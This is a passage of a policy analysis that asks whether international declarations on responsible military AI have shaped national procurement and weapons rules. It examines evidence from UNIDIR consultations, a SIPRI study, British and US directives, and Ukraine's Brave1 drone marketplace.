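UNIDIR's five regional consultations in 2025 produced the best evidence that the texts have had an effect. Afina, who attended all five, reports that participants said the Call to Action and the Blueprint for Action were informing their national policies and strategies. Some governments were writing guidelines on how their armed forces should approach AI. Participants also said REAIM's discussions and documents had informed Article 36 reviews, the legal checks on new weapons.

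Many strategies on military AI appeared in Africa between 2024 and 2025. Participants attributed this to the regional consultations that REAIM held in the first half of 2024, before the Blueprint existed. If the participants are right, the meetings mattered more than the text, and a government could have benefited without signing anything. A comparison of endorsers with non-endorsers would then miss part of REAIM's influence.

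Outsiders cannot check most of this. Afina does not name the governments behind the statements about impact or identify the passages they borrowed. "Informing" a strategy could mean anything from supplying a clause to being one of many documents an official had on file. The participants were also talking to the organisers. Two summit hosts, South Korea and Spain, paid for the study, and the third, the Netherlands, helps fund the UNIDIR programme that carried it out. That is no reason to think anyone invented the effects, but diplomats usually avoid criticising an initiative when its hosts ask whether it has been useful.

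More concretely, a footnote lists eight countries whose national AI strategies came up in the discussions: Azerbaijan, Egypt, Ghana, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, the Philippines and Vietnam. A researcher could compare the wording of those strategies with the REAIM texts. Some are general AI strategies that may cover the armed forces only by extension, so they could easily reflect civilian policy more than REAIM. Ghana and Kenya endorsed the Pathways to Action in 2026, but Egypt is missing from the Spanish list, so countries with a strategy do not always endorse the text.

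Some endorsers already had policies and may have signed because the text matched them. The declarations could still have influenced states new to the subject, which may start writing a policy because a summit put military AI on their agenda. Any influence is therefore likely to be greatest among these newcomers, which mostly have small AI programmes, and weakest among the states that make and use the most advanced systems.

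The claim about legal reviews is plausible because the law leaves reviewers with decisions that a non-binding text could influence. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) explain in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI study, that Additional Protocol I does not define "new" or "weapons, means and methods of warfare". Reviewers therefore have to decide whether retrained software needs a fresh review, and whether a program that ranks targets is a weapon at all. The best evidence of influence would be a review procedure that changed after an official read the Blueprint, but the participants' remarks on impact do not mention one.

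### Which principles came first?

Goussac and Boulanin examined how states are speeding up their purchases of military AI and whether their commitments to responsible use are part of the process. They reviewed public documents and research, held a closed workshop, and interviewed selected procurement officials and other specialists. They studied Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom in detail as illustrations, not as a representative sample. The Canadian and Dutch defence ministries funded the work.

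The researchers conclude that how these states carry out their commitments within the new procurement processes "remains difficult to establish". Contracts and test reports are often secret, so some changes may not be public. But the researchers had access to officials who buy these systems, and if the declarations had obviously changed purchasing, somebody would probably have mentioned an example they could publish.

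In their comparison of nine sets of principles, France's date from 2019, the United States' from 2020, the European Parliament's from 2021 and the United Kingdom's from 2022. The Political Declaration and the REAIM texts came later and share much of their content. NATO's entry is dated 2024, but it revises an older strategy. For these governments and institutions, the ideas seem to have moved mostly from national policy into the declarations.

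Japan is the exception. Its defence ministry published a guideline on responsible AI in the research and development of defence systems in June 2025, after three of the four declarations. The date is consistent with the declarations having influenced the guideline. So is its subject, because decisions made during development determine much of what a buyer can later test. But Goussac and Boulanin compare the principles without tracing where the Japanese drafters found them, and the drafters also had American, British and French models to work from.

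### Following one commitment through a purchase

Testing is a useful commitment to trace because it appears in all four declarations and because buyers have to put it in writing. Suppose a navy that has endorsed the declarations wants software to identify warships in video from a patrol drone. Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical military purchase into six phases, and each would produce a document in which the commitment could appear.

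| Phase | Document to look for | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of operational requirements | Statement of need | The exact use, such as identifying ships by day in a named sea area |
| Specification of technical requirements | Technical specification | A maximum error rate, including in fog and under jamming |
| Search for suppliers and call for tenders | Invitation to tender | A demand that bidders hand over test data and accept independent trials |
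| Evaluation, negotiation and selection | Evaluation report | Trial results, and a rule that a bidder who fails cannot win on price |
| Contract and delivery management | Contract and acceptance certificate | Payment only after the navy's own tests, with new tests after each major update |
| Review | In-service review or audit | A comparison of errors at sea with errors in the trials, and a decision to keep, repair or withdraw the software |

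A requirement left out early is hard to add later. If the statement of need is only "identify vessels", the testers do not know which conditions matter, and the supplier can choose favourable ones. By the fifth phase, the navy may have no contractual right to see the supplier's data.

Even a complete set of these documents would be weak evidence that a declaration had worked, because navies have their own reasons to test equipment and did so long before any summit on AI. Adherence to a commitment that benefits the buyer less would be better evidence. For instance, the Political Declaration asks states to reduce unintended bias. If the specification also limited how often the software may mistake fishing boats from one coastal community for military craft, the navy would be paying for a safeguard that mainly protects other people, which would suggest that the requirement may have come from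 the declaration.

The people who sign declarations rarely write procurement specifications. Goussac and Boulanin acknowledge that the international initiatives may have no institutional connection with procurement staff, and many participants in the UNIDIR consultations felt that the defence sector had been left out of the conversation. The SIPRI study recommends, as an "important first step", that procurement policies refer explicitly to a state's commitments on responsible AI, which suggests that most do not yet do so.

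### Britain's rules and Britain's deadlines

Britain has gone further than most countries in turning principles into instructions. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, an internal directive on dependable AI. It "mandates the application of ambitious, safe and responsible practices" in all defence projects that include AI. In response, each of the ministry's commands and component organisations nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer to check that it has suitable processes. This is fairly good evidence that the ministry has internalised the principles, since officials have to follow the directive even if they don't know about REAIM.

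The British reforms are poor evidence that a declaration caused the change. Britain published its policy paper "Ambitious, safe, responsible" in June 2022, eight months before the summit in The Hague. The senior officers were also in place before the matching international recommendation. The ministry published a report on their work in October 2025, and the Pathways suggested a "Chief Responsible AI Officer" in February 2026. If one influenced the other, the British reform may well have influenced the recommendation made in A Coruña. Goussac and Boulanin's account of the British reforms does not mention the declarations.

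The directive should affect every phase of a purchase, but a second British policy, the Integrated Procurement Model, governs the timetable. The model, which the ministry adopted in 2024, sets a maximum of five years for equipment programmes and three for digital ones. Its default method is "spiral development", in which the ministry fields a basic version quickly and improves it in use. Goussac and Boulanin find that the model contains no explicit explanation of how the commitment to responsible AI enters the process, although it requires expert checks on a programme's assumptions at the start.

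For the drone software, those checks could improve the statement of need. In the fourth phase, the ministry could use its AI Model Arena, a pilot platform launched in November 2025 that evaluates models for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The checks are harder to apply in the contract and review phases because, under spiral development, the software that passed acceptance tests in March may be different by September. The commitment to test therefore has to cover every significant update. The two policies are compatible as long as testing is quick. When it isn't, an official has to choose between missing a deadline and accepting a less thorough test. A record of those choices would be better evidence than either policy.

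### The United States after the change of government

The US defence department had the most developed rules on military AI before the declarations existed, and the current US government has turned against international work on the subject. The department's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 update, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The directive requires senior approval and realistic testing. A department plan from June 2022 also called for standard contract language on independent testing and on what happens when a system cannot be used ethically.

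Pressure to field systems quickly was already straining these rules under the Biden administration. In August 2023, three months before the final Political Declaration, the department began the Replicator initiative to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The department used a purchasing route that avoids the usual federal acquisition regulations. It said its ethical policies still applied, but Goussac and Boulanin find it unclear how staff could follow that guidance on such a short timetable.

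The Trump administration explicitly made speed the priority. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for an "AI-first" fighting force and ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the department then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

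The "any lawful use" standard does not directly contradict the Political Declaration, because it limits what a supplier may forbid, and the department could still test every system rigorously and train every operator. But much of the declaration covers good practice that the law does not clearly require, such as resisting automation bias. If legality becomes the only standard inside the department as well, those practices would become optional. The order also removes an outside check while the internal ones are under review.

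That review began on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed a memorandum ordering a rewrite of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The deadline fell in early September, and it remains unclear whether the department met it. At the end of September, Hegseth announced a four-star command for autonomous warfare, intended partly to address slow acquisition (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

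The memorandum keeps some of the earlier language. A summary by Small Wars Journal (2026) lists reliable, robust and controllable AI among its requirements, and says the new directive must ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. But while the principles of 2020 and the Political Declaration addressed unintended bias in a system's results, the memorandum forbids "ideological bias". The requirements that help commanders use a weapon effectively have changed less than the one that mainly protects the people it might be used against.

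Congress may preserve more. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to Liang. The bill would also require that operators be able to intervene, create a register of failures and near misses, and prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The House version left more to the department. The Senate draft would rely on the operational testing office to confirm that systems work, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which would make the legal duty to test much less effective if it left too few testers.

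The Senate text would do several things the Political Declaration asks for, but Liang traces it to the directive and to bills by individual senators, and does not mention the declaration. The directive had already survived changes of president in 2017 and 2021. The measures that have lasted in the United States are mostly domestic policy. The international commitment does not seem to have protected that policy from review, and its defenders in Congress have relied on American law.

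*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The declarations already cover such software when it only advises a commander. If the rewritten directive keeps a narrower definition, the United States could fully comply with its own weapons rules without applying them to some of the systems that its 2023 commitment covers.

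### Does battlefield pressure override the norms?

Supporters of the declarations can reply that an internalised norm can work without changing a minister's mind every time, because once buyers routinely demand a test, suppliers design the next product to pass it. Goussac and Boulanin see procurement as a good place to build in such demands, because the contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove.

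The objection is that armies drop such requirements when they are losing people. Ukraine is a test case. Russian jamming cuts the link between drones and their pilots, so Ukraine has bought drones that can complete part of an attack on their own. Brave1, a state initiative begun in April 2023, runs an online market where military units choose from more than 1,000 products. Any advantage may last only months before the enemy finds a countermeasure. In 2024 the digital ministry said it did not plan to propose regulation of AI in defence, because innovation had to stay fast.

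Yet Ukraine kept some form of review. Products that Brave1 funds or sells reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical check against Ukrainian law, the law of armed conflict and NATO-compatible standards. Goussac and Boulanin could find few details of how the check works, so it is unclear whether it would seriously hinder an unlawful weapon or is only a formality.

Pressure probably affects some commitments much more than others. A unit short of drones has a strong reason to find out which ones fail under jamming, so reliability testing should continue, although some of it will move from the proving ground to the front. People near the target then share the risk of each test. Slower checks, such as testing whether the software recognises a surrendering soldier, give the unit no immediate advantage and are easier to postpone.

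The pressure also reaches countries that are not fighting for survival. American officials cited Ukraine's experience when they promoted Replicator, and representatives of the defence companies Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that AI product cycles last weeks or months. A rule already built into procurement is more likely to survive such arguments than a diplomatic text, because somebody has to take responsibility for removing it. In Ukraine, useful evidence would be a case in which Brave1's reviewers refused to sell a drone that worked well at the front.
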